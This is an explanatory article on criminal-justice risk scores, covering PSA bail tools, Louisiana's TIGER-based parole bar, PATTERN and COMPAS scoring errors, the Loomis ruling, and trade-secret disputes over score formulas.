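| Preventable: a new arrest only if released without bail | 5 | 12 |
| Backlash: a new arrest only if the court requires bail | 5 | 1 |
| Hopeless: a new arrest either way | 35 | 8 |
| **New arrests if everyone goes free without bail** | **40** | **20** |
| **New arrests if everyone gets cash bail** | **40** | **9** |

A risk score would rate the people in Set X as twice as dangerous as those in Set Y, so a judge who followed it would require bail from Set X first. That bail would cause as many arrests as it prevented, while requiring bail from Set Y would prevent 11 arrests.

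Ordinary court records cannot show whether decisions would improve if judges followed the scores more often, as figures from the Utah trial illustrate. Among defendants for whom the PSA recommended release, judges working without the score released some and required cash bail from others. Within two years, 9.8% of those released were arrested again, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. The judges may have identified the riskier defendants, or bail may have made some defendants more likely to be rearrested, for instance by keeping them in jail long enough to lose a job.

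Imai and colleagues had the same files as the judges, so they could compare people whose files looked alike but who received different decisions. But nobody can see how the same person would behave both with and without bail. With good data, researchers can estimate the last two rows of the table but not the four above them, so the team valued outcomes only in ways that do not require knowing how many people are in each group.

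Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depended on how much harm the researchers attributed to cash bail. The more harm they assumed, the more often judges did better with the score than without it, largely because seeing it had made them more lenient. When the researchers also considered whether bail would have prevented an arrest, it was harder to tell whether the score had improved decisions. People who disagree about how harmful needless bail is could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the score helped.

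The objection is stronger against cash bail than against remand. People in jail cannot commit crimes in the community, so a prediction of what they would do if released is close to a prediction of what detention will prevent during that time. The prediction does not cover what they do after they get out, when the loss of a job or home may make crime more likely. Cash bail has a less direct effect on crime, because many people pay it and go free.

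Imai and colleagues have set out the theory but have not built a triage score that a court could use. Building one may be difficult. If bail improves the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested, as Danser and colleagues estimated for Dane County, a court would need a very large trial to identify them.

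## What happens when a score decides without a human?

In Louisiana, most prisoners with a moderate or high risk score cannot get a parole hearing, however well they have behaved. The number of people paroled there has fallen by more than three-quarters since the start of 2024. The score accounts for only part of that fall. The state also began requiring unanimous votes, a new governor replaced most of the parole board, and the number of eligible prisoners was already falling.

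Judges in Kentucky, Utah and Dane County could override a recommendation they disagreed with, but Louisiana's parole board cannot, because people whose score disqualifies them never come before it.

### How a planning tool became a bar

TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry, grew out of a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. One of its creators, Keith Nordyke, told ProPublica in 2025 that prisons were supposed to use it to find the people most likely to return and give them plenty of addiction counselling, therapy and job training. Parole officers also used the scores to decide whom to watch closely and whom to check on occasionally, according to LSU.

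A low score could also help someone get parole. Andrew Hundley received a life sentence for a murder he committed as a teenager. His TIGER score, which was calculated specially for his hearing, was low, and in 2016 the board released him after 19 years. TIGER became a regular part of parole decisions in 2018, and law students at LSU cited their clients' scores when they argued for release.

Before 2024, a low-risk rating could already make parole easier to get in Louisiana. Under the old rules, which Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), later Act 11, prints alongside the new ones, parole normally required the votes of all three members of a panel. Two votes were enough if the prisoner met certain conditions, including a year without a major disciplinary offense, 100 hours of pre-release classes and a low-risk rating. A prisoner with a moderate rating could still get parole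 if all three members voted for it.

Act 11 turned most of that list into conditions for any parole at all. It also lengthened the required clean disciplinary record from 12 months to 36 and extended the unanimous vote requirement to everyone. The changes took effect on August 1, 2024, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024). The Act does not mention TIGER. It requires a low-risk rating from a validated tool approved by the head of the corrections department, but does not define low risk. The department therefore chooses the tool, and the line between "low" and "moderate", which once helped to allocate counselling, now determines who can apply for parole.

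The Act's wording limits when the board may grant parole, but in practice the limit applies before the hearing. Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *Parole Eligibility and Types of Parole* (2024) states that the board has no authority over eligibility, which the corrections department determines. Under the procedure in the board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), a prisoner must meet the department's risk threshold before the board can schedule a hearing. For prisoners who get a hearing, the board's *Parole Decisions* (2024) lists the score last of eight factors and leaves the decision to the panel.

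A companion law abolished parole for most people whose offense took place on or after August 1, 2024. The Louisiana Legislature's *La. Stat. tit. 15 § 574.22* (2024) contains a few exceptions, mostly for people who were under 18 at the time. The score therefore matters mainly to people already in prison for older crimes, a group that will get smaller every year. Even specialists seem to have missed how the changes would affect these prisoners. Hundley now runs the Louisiana Parole Project, which helps people leaving prison. The group told supporters in *Our Perspective on Louisiana's 2024 Crime Special Session* that eligibility would not change for prisoners who were already eligible, but it did change for those with a moderate or high rating.

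### Why good conduct does not lower the score

TIGER's inputs include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and any earlier parole revocations. ProPublica found no input that covers what a person has done in prison to reform. The Congressional Research Service's *Risk and Needs Assessment in the Criminal Justice System* (2015) calls facts that cannot change "static" and those that can "dynamic". A man who was first arrested at 15 and later broke parole twice will have the same entries for age at first arrest and parole revocations after ten years of prison classes as on the day he arrived.

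Some details are uncertain because TIGER is a family of models. The ACLU's *TIGER Algorithmic Audit*, a project to check whether the models treat people equitably, lists several for risk, including one called "dynamic" and one called "institutional", but does not identify which one determines parole eligibility. The corrections department declined to answer ProPublica's questions about the tool. Prisoners have heard that the score is final. One of them, Calvin Alexander, said officials told him he could do nothing to change his.

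A score based on the past suited TIGER's original purpose reasonably well, because a prison deciding who most needs treatment wants to know who arrived with the highest risk. A parole board, however, wants to know whether the treatment worked. Suppose that, of 100 men with the same moderate score, the 50 who finished treatment have a 20% risk of returning to prison and the other 50 have a 60% risk. These numbers are invented, and treatment may achieve much less. A board that knew who had finished treatment could tell the two groups apart, but under the bar all 100 stay in prison.

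The new conditions also weaken the incentive to complete classes and treatment for the prisoners TIGER's makers most wanted to put through them. Low-risk prisoners must complete these programs to qualify for parole, but higher-risk prisoners cannot earn a hearing by doing so. Many can still shorten their sentences through "good time", the credit for good behaviour, so they still have some reason to cooperate. Alexander said that people around him had lost hope and turned to drugs and violence, but that is one prisoner's account.

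How many people does the bar keep in by mistake? LSU's article put TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more, compared with 62% for the older tool, and reported that about 42% of people returned to prison within five years. A forecast that nobody would return would have been right 58% of the time, so the older tool was barely worth having and TIGER was a real improvement. But 80% still leaves many errors. Take 1,000 prisoners, of whom 420 would return. Suppose TIGER rates 460 of them moderate or high, close to the actual share in Louisiana, and gets 200 wrong. The figures then have to work out as follows:

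| | Would return | Would not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high rating | 340 | 120 | 460 |
| Low rating | 80 | 460 | 540 |
| **Total** | **420** | **580** | **1,000** |

If the developers' own accuracy figure is correct, about one in four people with a disqualifying score would have stayed out of prison. This is a rough estimate because LSU did not explain how it measured accuracy.

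### Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen

Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. His daughter had a room ready for him in New Orleans. Two months before his parole hearing, due in September 2024, he learned by letter that he was no longer eligible for parole. TIGER had rated him a moderate risk. The score gives heavy weight to past parole violations, and he had once broken parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew.

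Alonzo Allen had the same risk rating and a similar criminal history. He was serving 40 years for carrying a gun and for drug offenses, and had twice had parole revoked. His prison record included write-ups for having a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. At his hearing in 2021, the warden praised his work on his addictions and pointed out that he kept taking classes after he had earned all the good time he could. A board member, Alvin Roche' Jr., asked Allen whether the risk tool might be wrong, and Allen thought it was. Under the old law, someone with his rating needed a unanimous vote to be released, and the panel voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later, he was sober, worked full time as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole.

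The two cases show how much a hearing could add. The warden's evidence was about the years since Allen's conviction, which the score left out. Alexander had similar evidence, as well as age and disabilities that a panel might have thought relevant, but no panel could consider any of it. Allen's success does not prove that his score was wrong, because most people with a moderate risk may well stay out of trouble, and ProPublica could have found others who did not.

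Even before the law changed, some board members refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score, former members told ProPublica. Tony Marabella, a retired judge who sat on the board until 2024, gave more weight to conduct and completed programs. For prisoners with moderate scores, Act 11 in effect required every member to follow the strictest members' policy.

### How much of the fall in parole is due to the score?

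About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have moderate or high risk ratings, but the bar affects fewer people than that because many of them were ineligible for parole for other reasons. Between August 1 and December 13, 2024, the parole board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores. The number of people affected is higher, since this count leaves out anyone who never got a hearing date.

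The number of people paroled fell from 858 in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 to 185 in his first two years, as ProPublica reported in January 2026. The table combines its figures for the earlier period with the board's for 2024 and 2025:

| | 2022 and 2023 together | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 343 | 391 |
| People paroled | 858 | 71 | 114 |
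| Share of hearings ending in parole | 48% | 21% | 29% |

(ProPublica counts 714 hearings for the last two years, slightly fewer than the board's 734.)

Both the number of parole hearings and the approval rate fell. If the board had held the 714 hearings ProPublica reported but approved people at the old rate, it would have paroled about 340 people. If it had held as many hearings as before but approved people at the new rate, it would have paroled about 460. The drop in hearings therefore accounts for between 40% and 77% of the fall in paroles, depending on which change is counted first.

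The score can explain only why fewer hearings took place. Screening out higher-risk applicants should, if anything, have raised the success rate among the rest. That rate instead fell sharply, partly because of human decisions. Landry appointed five of the seven board members, and two of his appointees voted for release in only about 21% of cases. One of them, Steve Prator, cast the only vote against Tyrone Charles, who was 53 and had spent three decades in prison for an armed robbery at the age of 20. Under the old rules, two votes out of three could have been enough for Charles if he met the other conditions. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, says another reason for the fall is that more of the remaining prisoners committed violent or sexual crimes. The board's 2025 report puts the share who committed violent crimes at 55%, up from 43% in 2012.

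The number of hearings also fell for reasons unrelated to the score. A 2017 law made many more nonviolent prisoners eligible, and the board heard their cases over the next few years. Hundley told WWNO (2023), a New Orleans public radio station, that paroles were dropping because fewer people were eligible, and that the board was not responsible. Then the new members had to train, and hearings did not resume until March 20, 2024, according to the board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). This helps explain why the board held more hearings in 2025, when the bar applied all year, than in 2024, when it applied for only five months. The rule about 36 clean months excluded more people.

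As a rough estimate, the score might explain somewhat more than a third of the fall in hearings from around 890 a year to 391, since 70 cancellations in four and a half months is a pace of about 190 a year. If between 29% and 48% of the cancelled hearings had ended in parole, the bar would be preventing 55 to 90 releases a year, out of a total fall of about 315. The true number could be higher, because the 70 is a minimum, or lower, because people with moderate scores probably did worse than average at hearings and some of them would have failed the 36-month rule too. On these figures, the new board and the unanimity rule probably kept more people in prison than the algorithm did.

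People in Alexander's position are still worse off than Charles in one respect. Charles lost his case, but he was able to apologise to his victim and bring a witness who offered him housing and work, and he can apply again after some years. A prisoner with a fixed moderate score can only wait for the end of the sentence or a commutation, which shortens the sentence and needs four votes from the pardon board and the governor's approval. The board expects more applications for commutation as a result.

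### The arguments for and against the bar

Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote Act 11, told a Senate committee that the most deserving prisoners had to wait because so many hopeless applications were reaching the board. ProPublica found little sign that the board was overloaded, since it heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. Even if there was a backlog, the board could have heard low-risk applicants first and everyone else later. Act 11 instead requires it to schedule hearings in the order prisoners applied, where feasible.

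Landry argued on public safety grounds, describing early release as a revolving door that returned violent criminals to their neighbourhoods. The state's own figures do not fit that description well. Within five years, 22.2% of people released on parole were back in prison, compared with 40.3% of those who served out their sentences. The board picked the people it thought safest, so the gap does not prove that parole prevents crime, but it does suggest that the board was fairly good at picking them when it could still choose people with moderate scores.

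The better argument for the bar is that people in prison cannot commit crimes outside it, and those with higher scores are on average more likely to commit crimes if released. But most of them will get out eventually. The board has begun reviewing prisoners whose scores rule out parole but who will soon be released on good time, to see whether they need special conditions of supervision. For this group the bar delays release, and any safety it provides lasts only until they get out.

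A year in a Louisiana prison costs about $37,000 per person, and a year of parole supervision about $2,200. At those averages, the state will spend roughly $174,000 more on Alexander if he serves his last five years inside than if it had paroled him at the start of them. The Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, has forecast that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons (cited in Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026, *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*). Most of that growth would presumably come from abolishing parole for new offenses. The population had risen by only about 1,700 in Landry's first two years.

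Critics also expect the bar to affect Black prisoners most, as they make up nearly two-thirds of the state's prison population. Megan Stevenson, the economist who studied Kentucky's bail law, argues that counting drug convictions makes the score reflect unequal policing, since Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at similar rates. She similarly objects to counting work history, because it makes poorer people less eligible for parole than richer ones. These are good reasons to suspect a racial gap, but the ACLU's project page reports no results, and nobody seems to have published ratings by race.

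Keith Jones, who served on the board from 2018 to 2020, objected to the board's loss of judgment. If a score the prisoner cannot influence overrides the board, he asked, "Why have a parole board?" He and two other former members did not object to using TIGER as one factor among many. Seven national experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically rule out large parts of its prison population.

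### Does the bar increase punishment after the fact?

The U.S. Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, including those that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that Louisiana's bar on parole appears to do this. The chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, and Act 11 took that chance away from people like Alexander years after their crimes, based on a score they cannot improve.

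The board could always have refused Alexander parole, so the state can argue that he lost only a chance of release. Courts have ruled both ways on changes of this kind. The federal appeals court for Louisiana and Texas held that applying a Texas law to older crimes might be unconstitutional (Clarke, *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation*). The law required a two-thirds vote of the whole board for certain prisoners, instead of a majority vote of a small panel. In 2013 the same court upheld stricter Louisiana rules on commutation, which allowed the pardon board to deny a hearing and made prisoners wait longer to reapply (Clarke, *Fifth Circuit Holds Louisiana Commutation Changes Not Ex Post Facto*). The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2025) rejected a challenge to a rule about what evidence a parole board could consider. It reasoned that the change created no risk of extra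 punishment because the law at the time of the crimes had already allowed the board to consider the same information.

Louisiana's bar looks more vulnerable to legal challenge than the New Jersey rule. Before August 2024, a unanimous panel could release someone with a moderate score, as one did in Allen's case, but afterwards no panel could. The Texas case is a closer comparison, and a complete bar is harsher than a higher vote threshold. However, a court might treat the lost chance of release as speculative, because some members never voted to release anyone with such a score.

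No court appears to have ruled on the low-risk requirement, and the legislature has left it in place. Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 208* (2025) applied the 36-month disciplinary rule to more groups, including some older prisoners and people serving life. It also created one exception to the low-risk requirement, which allows prisoners facing deportation to get a special parole hearing without a low-risk rating if the governor and the local district attorney approve. Sex offenders and people convicted of the more serious violent crimes do not qualify. In 2026 the legislature made minor changes to the rules for people who committed their crimes as juveniles but kept the low-risk requirement, according to Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026).

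### Federal prisons, immigration detention and Michigan

The federal prison score, PATTERN, also restricts early release but allows more exceptions. In 2015, the Congressional Research Service described a proposal to let prisoners earn credits by taking part in programs that reduce their risk, and use those credits to move out of prison sooner. Congress adopted a version in the First Step Act of 2018. Prisoners with minimum or low PATTERN scores can use their credits to move earlier to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. Those with medium or high scores can earn credits but generally cannot use them unless a warden approves.

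PATTERN differs from TIGER in two ways that would have mattered to Alexander. It takes some account of conduct and programs in prison, so prisoners can lower their scores, although age and criminal history limit how far. The warden can also make an exception for someone whose score is still too high. But the arrangement has the same basic weakness as Louisiana's. A person just above the cut-off can do everything the programs require and get no earlier release for it. Scoring errors can have the same effect.

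Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a risk tool to help its officers decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed. In 2017 the agency reportedly altered the tool so that it no longer recommended release for anyone. Officers still had the authority to release people, but no longer had a recommendation to support doing so. Release rates then halved, which fits Albright's argument about shared blame, although the agency had also changed the tool's predictions. An agency can make such a change without anyone else's approval, unlike Louisiana's bar, which the legislature had to vote on in public.

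Michigan's new system is less directly tied to release. Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the state planned to start a pilot in selected men's prisons on December 1, 2026, using a tool developed with the nonprofit Recidiviz to help set security levels. These levels determine how freely prisoners can move, how closely staff watch them and which activities they can join. They could still affect parole indirectly, because prisoners at lower levels can have more access to job training and college courses, which many parole boards consider.

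The pilot uses data that staff can analyse continuously, while the old system used information collected at scheduled reviews. A prisoner's recent behaviour could therefore change his level fairly quickly, which TIGER's critics say is not possible in Louisiana. The corrections department expects predictions of violence to become about 30% more accurate but has not explained the figure. It might mean, for example, that the new system would identify 26 of every 100 men who go on to commit violence, up from 20 under the old one. The department's announcement does not call the tool artificial intelligence, although Recidiviz says its wider platform uses AI. The state has not said whether staff will be able to override a classification.

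## What goes wrong inside a score, and can the person scored challenge it?

Most of the documented errors are clerical. Somebody ticks the wrong box, overlooks a jail sentence or misprints a table of points. The person scored can sometimes prove a mistake on the form, but has almost no way to find one in the formula, and courts have let companies keep their formulas secret.

### Wrong answers on the form

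Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when he took part in an armed robbery of a car dealership that left an employee dead. In July 2016, after he had served 26 years, New York's parole board denied him parole. He had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction and had a job and a home waiting, but the board was concerned about his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer he wrote to from prison, told his story in Washington Monthly (2017).

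The problem was question 19 on the form, which asks a member of staff whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". The employee who filled it in ticked yes. New York's version of COMPAS also uses the official disciplinary record, so the software had both his record and an opinion that contradicted it.

Rodríguez found the mistake himself. He could not look up how much question 19 counted, because COMPAS's maker keeps the weights secret, so he asked other prisoners to show him their results. One man's answers matched his except on that question. When another man's answer to it was changed from yes to no, and no others were changed, his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This was close to a controlled experiment, but it measured the effect only for that man.

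In September 2016 a coordinator at the prison agreed in writing that the answer should be changed, but nobody changed it. Rodríguez filed a formal grievance, and in January 2017 he went back to the board with the same score. This time the board released him, so the score alone did not decide his case, but the wrong answer may have kept him in prison six months longer. A routine software check could have caught the error without anyone knowing the formula, because it is easy to flag a yes on question 19 when a prisoner has had no infractions for years.

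In San Francisco, the reported error favoured the defendant. Police arrested Lamonte Mims, 19, on July 4, 2017, for having a gun while on felony probation. A week later, a judge followed the PSA's recommendation and released him to a program with regular check-ins (KPBS, 2017). On July 16, a robber shot and killed Edward French at Twin Peaks. Prosecutors charged Mims and another suspect, whom they identified as the shooter, with murder.

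ABC7 News traced the problem to the sheet's ninth item, whether the person had ever served a sentence. It was marked no, although Mims had served three months. A past sentence adds two points to the PSA's total for a new arrest, which raises the new-arrest score by one step unless it is already 6. The nonprofit that prepared the sheet, the San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project, wrote to the judges that a correct sheet would not have recommended release.

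Officials disagreed about whether there had been an error. NBC Bay Area's *Victim's Sister Blames Judge for Releasing Suspect 5 Days Before Twin Peaks* reported that a spokesman for the district attorney blamed a miscalculation. A sheriff's spokeswoman later told KQED that the city had rerun the numbers several times and that the calculation was correct. Rerunning the arithmetic would not reveal a wrong input, which may explain the disagreement.

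The question came up within about six weeks of the hearing, and only because of the killing. The judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had all seen the sheet. If ABC7's account is right, a second person comparing item nine with the jail records would have found the error. Reporters are much less likely to investigate a wrong answer that keeps a harmless person in jail, so the publicly known cases are probably a skewed sample of the errors.

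A form can also be misleading when every answer matches the records. In June 2025, court watchers for Davis Vanguard (2025) saw a San Francisco judge issue a warrant for a defendant who had missed a hearing because the court had given out the wrong date, a mistake the judge acknowledged. Under the PSA's rules, the warrant makes this count as a missed hearing. If police arrested the defendant again within two years, it could add two points to the total for missing court and one to the total for a new arrest.

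### Wrong points

Errors in the formula affect many more people at once. The First Step Act requires the Justice Department to review PATTERN, the federal prison score, every year and publish the results. Prisons began using it in January 2020. Two outside consultants hired that August found several errors in the autumn.

The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) lists four misprints in the published scoring tables. On the scale that predicts violence by men, for example, the points for time since the last serious incident appeared as 0, 2, 4 and 6 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the item counted double. Prison staff had been using the misprinted values. The Bureau of Prisons rescored 1,745 people whose risk level was wrong as a result.

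The consultants also found that the developers had fitted the weights to miscoded data, which recorded joining a program as completing it and each day of work in a prison factory as a separate work program. When the consultants corrected the data and refitted the model, 37 of the 60 possible weights changed.

They then applied the provisional corrected version to everyone in federal custody on November 28, 2020. About 11% of men and 10% of women moved to another of the four risk levels. WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022) reported that about 14,000 people were in the wrong category, a figure that probably comes from this analysis.

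Most of them would not have gained or lost eligibility for early release, because that depends only on the line between low and medium risk. Among men, 5,130 were placed on the wrong side of that line. The error harmed 2,793 of them, who were rated medium but belonged in the low group, and helped the other 2,337, who were rated low but belonged in a higher group.

A third check found the biggest discrepancy. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* reports that the Bureau used software to recalculate scores that staff had worked out by hand, and that the two risk levels differed for more than 20% of people in custody. The prison system held about 122,000 men alone, so at least 24,000 people had mismatched levels, many times the number affected by the misprints. Gaps in the software's data may explain some of the mismatches.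 Even so, the result supports the PSA's rule that software must add up the points, and the Bureau could have run the same comparison in the tool's first month.

### Missing records

Utah's software could not read some records from other states. It produced no PSA for people with those records, so the judge had to decide without a score. Imai and colleagues don't know how many people this affected but describe the share as "not huge".

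That is a fairly safe way for a tool to fail, because the judge can see that something is missing. It would be worse if the software treated an unreadable record as a clean one and reported a low score. ABC7 reported much the same failure in a single entry for Mims, where a sentence he had served was recorded as a "no". An agency can easily monitor gaps like Utah's by counting the arrested people who get no score each month. Finding false clean records is harder, because someone has to search the other state's or county's files.

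### Old data and unusual people

A score can also become less accurate over time even if everyone fills in the forms correctly, a problem researchers call drift. The score's weights reflect how people behaved, and how police responded, in the years the data came from. If a court starts sending text reminders, fewer people will miss hearings, and a score fitted to earlier cases will overstate the risk.

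PATTERN's reviewers found possible signs of it. They fitted the weights to people released from 2009 to 2013, then tested the tool on later groups. For Black men released in 2014 and 2015, the general reoffending scale showed no significant bias relative to white men with the same scores. It overpredicted reoffending by 2% for those released in 2016 and by 3% for those released in 2017, which the reviewers say may be a trend. These percentages are relative, so a 3% error means roughly a forecast of 50% when the true rate is 48.5%.

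The delay in finding drift matters more than its size so far. PATTERN predicts outcomes over the three years after release, so the reviewers had to wait until 2020 for complete results on people released in 2017, and they published in December 2021. Policing could have changed again by then. Pretrial cases usually finish sooner, so a county could find drift in a bail score earlier, but HRDAG notes that jurisdictions rarely test their tools on local cases.

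Another problem is that some of the people scored differ from those in the data. PATTERN's developers dropped about a fifth of the available records, mostly because prisoners admitted before September 2006 lacked an assessment that the model needed. They set the weights using people released no later than September 2013, so few of them can have served more than about seven years. Yet the Bureau also scores people who have been in prison for decades.

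The forecast for someone who entered prison at 20 and is now 55 may still be accurate. The developers could not establish this from their own tests because they left the same long-serving prisoners out of the test group. Checking the person's form would not help either, since every answer on it could be correct even if the forecast is wrong.

### Twenty-two assessments in San Francisco

The nonprofit in the Mims case was still scoring San Francisco's defendants in 2026. The sheriff's office, which held the contract, began formally evaluating the nonprofit's work only in 2025. Staff checked 22 PSAs and judged them 98% accurate, against a goal of 85%. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials' (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) objected that the sample was only 0.27% of the 8,134 assessments the nonprofit completed in 2025.

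The sheriff's office must have counted something other than whole assessments to get 98%, because 98% of 22 is 21.56. If it checked nine facts on each sheet, it checked 198 facts in total, and four errors would give 98%. If those errors were on four different sheets, 18% of the sheets contained an error. The published figure does not show whether any error changed a score or a recommendation.

The court put the margin of error for the sample of 22 at 20 to 21%. That figure comes from a standard formula for results near 50%, which exaggerates the uncertainty when a result is close to 100%. The objection to the sample size is still sound, because if one sheet in ten were wrong, a random sample of 22 would show no errors about one time in ten, while more than 800 people a year would have a faulty assessment. The court suggested that 300 to 400 would be a more usual sample. If each sheet took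 15 minutes to check, one person could check 400 in two and a half weeks.

The San Francisco Superior Court (2026) announced in May that the Adult Probation Department would take over the nonprofit's work. The court also complained that the nonprofit had sometimes reported people for breaking the terms of their release when they were meeting all of them, a mistake that can put someone back in jail. It added that the chief executive signed every report, so judges could not question the staff who knew the defendant.

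The nonprofit told Mission Local (2026) that it stood by its data and had answered every request from the court. The two sides published different success rates for its clients in 2025, 94% and about 70%, largely because one counted new charges in court and the other counted arrests. According to *S.F.'s trailblazing pretrial program is closing. Its replacement isn't ready* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026), the nonprofit had mostly stopped taking new clients by September and its replacement was not ready. Nobody had established how many of the 8,134 assessments were wrong, and moving the work to another agency will not show how many were.

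### What the court decided in *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis brought the best-known legal challenge to a risk score. Police in Wisconsin arrested him in 2013 while he was driving a car that had been used in a shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years in prison.

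Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways:

- He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but could not check the score because the formula was secret.
- He had a right to an individual sentence, but the score described how a group of similar people had behaved.
- COMPAS took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three claims in 2016. On the first, it reasoned that Loomis could check his report for accuracy because he could see the questions and answers, and most of the answers came from public records or from him. On the second, it accepted that a sentence based on the score alone could be a problem, but found that the judge had given other reasons and would have imposed the same sentence without the score. On the third, it held that counting sex made the score more accurate, since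 men and women reoffend at different rates, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

The court did set limits. A judge may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge in writing that the company keeps the formula secret, that scores describe groups, that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it rates too many minority defendants as high risk, and that its makers designed it for prison and probation staff. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

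Rodríguez's case makes the court's response on accuracy look weak. He could see his answers, proved that one was wrong and got a written admission, but the board still received the old score. He would not have known that the answer mattered if other prisoners had not shown him their forms.

Critics doubt that the warnings have much effect. The *Harvard Law Review* objected in 2017 that they advise caution without giving judges the information to decide how cautious to be. Because every report carries the same warning, it cannot show a judge that a particular score depends on a wrong answer to question 19. A judge who takes the warnings seriously can discount all the scores but cannot tell which ones are bad.

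### Trade secrets and disclosure laws

In January 2022 Martha Rayner, a law professor at Fordham, asked New York's corrections department how COMPAS turns a parole applicant's answers into scores. She also asked for the cut-offs between risk levels, the data on the comparison group and any studies of the tool's accuracy in New York. The department refused everything. She sued, and lost 20 months after her request in Supreme Court, Albany County's *Matter of Rayner v New York State Dept. of Corr* (2023). (In New York, the Supreme Court is a trial court.)

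The judge read 326 pages of records in private and ruled that the technology was a trade secret. He reasoned that another company with access to the formula could supply the state with the same tool at a much lower price. He added that only the legislature could create an exception for the public interest in parole.

Rayner wanted to make the records public. A person contesting a score needs less, perhaps only the weights applied to their own answers. Wexler argues in Washington Monthly that courts could order companies to disclose these to the defence and forbid it to share them, as judges often do when businesses sue each other. Companies reply that leaks could ruin them. The experience of firms that sell DNA-analysis software suggests this fear is exaggerated. The maker of STRmix gives defendants access to its code on these terms, and claimed 54% of the US market.

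Some legislatures have required more openness. Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial scores lets the public inspect the records used to build and test a tool. It also gives defendants the right to see the calculations and data behind their own scores, and prevents companies from using trade secrecy to withhold them in a criminal case. A California law passed the same year requires agencies to validate their pretrial tools at least every three years and publish the results. Both laws concern pretrial scores, so neither would have helped a parole applicant like Rodríguez.

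Idaho's law helps a defendant who already suspects a mistake and has a lawyer to pursue it. The annual federal review of PATTERN doesn't depend on the person having a suspicion or a lawyer, and it led to new scores for 1,745 people who may never have known anything was wrong. Compulsory checks would probably help a state catch more errors than disclosure alone.

### Parole applicants have fewer rights

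The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979) that the Constitution gives prisoners no right to parole. If a state's law creates a real expectation of release, the applicant is entitled to little more than a chance to be heard and an explanation of any refusal. A defendant at sentencing has a lawyer and can insist on accurate information, while some parole applicants cannot attend the hearing.

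New York's courts also review the parole board's decisions only narrowly, but an applicant can still win. *DENIAL OF PAROLE WAS IRRATIONAL, SUPREME COURT REVERSED (SECOND DEPT)* (New York Appellate Digest, 2018) describes the case of a man who had committed a murder at 17, earned three college degrees in prison and received a low COMPAS rating. The appeal court found the board's refusal to grant him parole irrational.

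His low score was part of his case. The board must also explain in writing any refusal that departs from the COMPAS score, according to San Quentin News. That rule helps applicants with low scores but not those with mistakenly high ones, because refusing them is consistent with the score.

Applicants also struggle to find out what would persuade the board. New York Focus' *Demystifying the New York Parole Board's Murky Decisions* (2023) reports that the corrections department had fought for more than five years to withhold documents prepared for board members, including hypothetical decisions and sample wording.

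### What a defendant could find in a few minutes

The PSA gives a defendant the best chance of spotting an error, because the printout lists the nine facts and the events behind them, and the points are public. In the version of Sam's case where he was arrested at 22, his 7 points for a new arrest led Dane County's framework to recommend cash bail. Suppose he missed his court date last year because a clerk gave him the wrong day. Without that missed date, he would have 6 points and a score of 4 for a new arrest, his score for missing court would fall from 4 to 2, and the framework would recommend a signature bond.

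Sam may remember the mix-up, but he has to mention it to a lawyer he might have met minutes earlier. The lawyer has to realise which line of the sheet the mix-up affects, and the commissioner has to believe him, probably with nothing in writing from the clerk. Even then, the score is correct under the PSA's definition, so the lawyer would have to ask for an override.

Many people do not get even that opportunity. In Utah, the first decision comes without a hearing. The City and County of San Francisco says cases that qualify for early review must reach a judge within eight hours of the jail confirming the person's identity. The PSA there arrives before the first court appearance.

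A lawyer's presence does not guarantee time to check the sheet. Civil Rights Corps' *San Mateo County Superior Court Complaint* (2024) asked the court in the neighbouring county to ensure that defendants could talk privately with their lawyers before that appearance and that the lawyers had time to read the papers. In October 2025 the San Francisco Superior Court changed its procedures because public defenders were unavailable (*Temporary Change to Criminal Case Processes*, 2025).

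Defence lawyers also have no reason to point out errors that help their clients. The prosecutor or the judge would have had to notice that a jail sentence was missing from Mims's sheet, and French's sister told ABC7 that nobody had opposed Mims's release.

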